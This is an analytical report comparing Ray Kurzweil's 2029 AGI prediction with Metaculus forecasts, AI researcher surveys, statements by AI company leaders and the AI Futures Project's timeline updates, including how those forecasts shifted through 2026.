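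Mathematics has been the biggest surprise. In ESPAI's 2024 wave, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to one. Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, finds that experts forecast the previous 18 months better than superforecasters and the public did, but still underestimated the pace of progress.

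Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, so they haven't always underestimated AI. Those forecasts matter here because LEAP and ESPAI both define their targets by the work people do. A forecaster could be badly wrong about math problems and still be roughly right about when AI will match good professionals in every office job.

Still, the record is a good reason to think that AGI may come earlier than the surveys suggest. It's also a reason to treat Wave 8 as slightly out of date, because it closed four months before the Millennium Prize result and some panelists may have changed their dates since. But Kurzweil's claim is about what experts say. If AGI arrives in 2029, he will have been right about the date while most of the experts in these surveys expected it much later.

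## Metaculus forecasts and AI company leaders whose dates are close to 2029

Surveys of AI researchers give Kurzweil little support, but the Metaculus forecasts he usually cites are much closer to his date. In early December 2026, the median date on the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* was April 15, 2030, three and a half months after the end of 2029. Some leaders of AI companies give dates of 2029 or earlier.

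### How Metaculus arrives at a date

Metaculus is a forecasting site, not an opinion poll or a betting market, founded by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin. On a question about dates, each user submits a probability distribution for when they think the event will happen, and can revise it at any time. Metaculus combines these into a "community prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight and excludes bots by default. Once the answer is known, the site scores the forecasters.

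The extra weight on recent forecasts keeps the date current, but it also means the date can jump when the most active users react to news, even if no one else has changed their mind.

Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that anyone can sign up. The site therefore offers a track record in place of credentials. On questions that resolved in 2021, the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.108, where 0 is perfect and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. That is a good result, but it is weak evidence of how well the same people can date an unprecedented event years ahead.

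### What the two main questions ask

Metaculus has two main questions about AGI. A user opened *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) in January 2020, and Metaculus opened the harder "general AI" question that August. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarizes the conditions for weakly general AI. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has a copy of the harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which reproduces that question's conditions in full.

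| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, by convincing judges that the human is the machine | Two hours, with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose the machine |
| Knowledge | 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a multiple-choice test that takes knowledge of the world | At least 75% in every subject of a broad question-and-answer test, and 90% on average |
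| Math or coding | 75th percentile on the SAT math section, working from images of the pages | 90% of interview-level programming problems right on the first attempt |
| Other | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

In both cases one unified system has to do everything. Several specialized programs bolted together would not count.

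The conditions for weakly general AI are easier to meet than any target Kurzweil has described. They are meant to be tasks a typical college graduate can do easily, and an AI could do them all and still fall far short of human-level intelligence.

Metaculus's definition of general AI is a closer match to Kurzweil's prediction. It includes a two-hour Turing test, the same length as each conversation in his wager with Mitch Kapor. But it also requires the AI to build a model car, while his original prediction was only about text. He now describes AGI as a computer that can do anything a human can do, which is far more than the four tasks in Metaculus's definition.

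80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by a careers-advice nonprofit, criticizes the general AI definition as both too strict and too loose. The definition includes robotics, which lags behind other kinds of AI, so a system could do remote jobs or help with scientific research without meeting it. But it doesn't require long projects or original scientific ideas, so a system that met it could still be unable to do most remote jobs.

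### How the dates moved

Neither question existed when Kurzweil gave his talks in 2016 and 2017, so he can't have meant Metaculus when he said then that experts were moving closer. The table shows the forecasts since 2020. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* supplies most of the figures up to 2023. Those for June 2024, the month Kurzweil's book came out, come from *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* by the explainer site AISafety.info. The general AI figures for 2020 and February 2026 are from 80,000 Hours, and the rest are from copies of Metaculus pages.

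| Time of forecast | General AI | Weakly general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 50 years away | 2050 |
| 2022 | Mid-2057 | October 2042 |
| 2023 | October 2031 | January 2026 |
| June 2024 | 2031 | 2027 |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | – |
| Mid-2025 | July 2033 | February 2027 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2027 |
| February 2026 | 2033 | – |
| Mid-2026 | February 2033 | June 2028 |
| Second half of 2026 | November 2030 | September 2027 |
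| Early December 2026 | April 2030 | – |

Metaculus's date for general AI moved about 26 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, twice as far as the ESPAI date for HLMI moved between that survey's 2022 and 2023 editions. By early 2025 it was within months of Kurzweil's date. It then slipped by more than three years and stayed in 2033 for about a year. In October 2025 it was three and a half years later than Kurzweil's. It moved back toward 2029 in the second half of 2026.

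Even when the median is close to 2029, the forecast is spread over many years. When the Metaculus median for general AI was November 2030, the middle half of the distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036, which implies a one in four chance that it arrives after October 2036.

Metaculus forecasters can also be too early. In 2023, their median for the weakly general question was January 2026, but that month passed with the question still open, and the new median was more than a year and a half later. One miss doesn't prove much, since a median allows a 50% chance of a later date. The question's conditions may also have contributed to the miss. Nobody has a strong incentive to make a leading model play *Montezuma's Revenge*, so the question could stay open for some time after a capable enough system exists.

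### Which question agreed with Kurzweil

Kurzweil writes in his 2024 book that the Metaculus forecast matched his 2029 date in May 2022 and later moved as early as 2026. He doesn't say which question he means, but his numbers fit the one on weakly general AI much better than the one on general AI. The forecast for weakly general AI reached 2026, while the one for general AI was at 2031. In 2022, according to The Decoder, the general AI forecast was still at 2057. The 2042 date that Kurzweil quoted on the Lex Fridman Podcast also matches the October 2042 forecast for weakly general AI.

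Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) asked users to guess what the site's best forecasters would say two years later about when AGI would arrive. The answer was June 2030, close to the 2030 that Kurzweil mentioned on the podcast that September. Metaculus opened this question in July 2020, a month before the general AI question, so it presumably refers to the weaker AI question.

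If this is right, the forecast matched Kurzweil's date only for a much less demanding milestone than his. The match was also brief. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) reported a median of 2036 for what appears to be the same question, so the forecast moved from 2050 to 2036, back out to 2042, and then through 2029 to 2026 in about three years. When the book came out, the forecasts were 2027 for weakly general AI and 2031 for general AI.

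### Forecasts for a long Turing test

The closest match to Kurzweil's original prediction is a less popular Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). In October 2025 its median forecast was May 10, 2029, which is in Kurzweil's predicted year, although only 175 people had contributed. The median for Metaculus' general AI question that month was June 2033. The four-year gap suggests that Metaculus users thought the general AI question's other conditions, probably robotics above all, would be harder to meet than the Turing test.

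In the same month, Metaculus users gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning the wager, which is hard to reconcile with this forecast for a long Turing test. A median of May 2029 and a 25% chance of October 2033 or later imply only about a 55% chance by the end of 2029. The two groups of forecasters disagreed, unless those forecasting the wager thought its test was much easier, which its rules don't suggest.

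Other crowds have been less confident about the wager than Metaculus forecasters. When a user set up Manifold's *AGI When?*, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a pass at about 88%, and Manifold traders put it at 58%.

### What company leaders expect

Among the leaders, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has the view closest to Kurzweil's. In October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he suggests training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing if it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Earlier in 2026 he had said three to five years, though Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, notes that other outlets reported longer ranges.

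His co-founder Shane Legg distinguishes "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from "full AGI", which can do everything human minds have achieved, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg gives a 50 percent chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

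Legg expects full AGI three to six years after 2028, or between 2031 and 2034, so Kurzweil's date falls between Legg's two milestones. Minimal AGI would count as human-level if that means about as capable as an ordinary adult. But Kurzweil's recent descriptions, which include expertise in thousands of fields, sound more like full AGI, which Legg expects after 2029.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is more optimistic than either. In January 2025, as Kanchwala notes, he expected AI to outperform nearly everyone at nearly everything no later than early 2028. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but says it should be more precise and argues that it probably won't come true.

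AI company leaders see the next generation of models before anyone else. They also raise money on the promise of what those models will do, and few people would choose to run an AGI company if they thought AGI was a century away. Even so, Todd found that they were only slightly too optimistic about the 18 months up to October 2026. Things they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

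That means multiplying the times they forecast by one to three. Nobody knows whether the same correction works for longer forecasts. If it does, Hassabis's two to three years become two to nine, and AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2035.

### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group that became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. It sells no AI models. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10, its forecasters give dates for two milestones, on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down:

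- **A superhuman AI researcher** is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All of the forecasters think this will probably arrive in 2027.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI** is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. They give it a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

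The second milestone resembles Kurzweil's current description of AGI. These forecasters think there is about an even chance that it comes two years before his date, so they consider 2029 late.

Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was a report by METR, which estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. They inferred that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They then extrapolated several recent trends and got dates for the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

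A lot depends on that one estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The forecasters also warn that they published in a hurry and may have made modeling errors. Their dates have moved both later and earlier, as those on Metaculus have. When *AI 2027* came out, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. By the start of 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group, had a median of late 2029 for AI that could replace a company's software engineers, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it up to mid-2028.

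Others who follow the subject closely found the November update a little too strong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also complains that people who compare "timelines" are often predicting dates for different events, from the automation of AI research to visible effects on the physical world.

### Can either group speak for AI experts?

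Hassabis, Legg and Amodei are AI experts, but they are three people at two companies. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a much broader group of experts for LEAP in spring 2026, and their median forecast was 2050.

About 1,900 people have forecast Metaculus's general AI question, but Metaculus did not select them for their knowledge of AI. 80,000 Hours suspects that they are unusually interested in AI, which could make their dates earlier than those of a more typical group.

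Like Kurzweil, AISafety.info treats Metaculus as a source of expert opinion. Its article begins by telling readers that experts expect human-level AI within their lifetime, then lists Metaculus among the evidence. In an online discussion, *Metaculus is not an aggregator of expert predictions*, someone objected that this would mislead anyone unfamiliar with the site, since most of its forecasters are not specialists. The defense was that Metaculus's record compares well with that of many AI experts. That may be a good reason to trust its forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but it doesn't make them a measure of what experts believe.

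The groups also influence each other. Metaculus lists the AI Futures Project's November update among the factors that could bring the general AI date forward, and that update relied heavily on METR's report about progress inside Anthropic. When forecasters, analysts and company leaders all move toward earlier dates in the same few months, some of them are reacting to the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker support for those dates than it would be if they had reached them independently.
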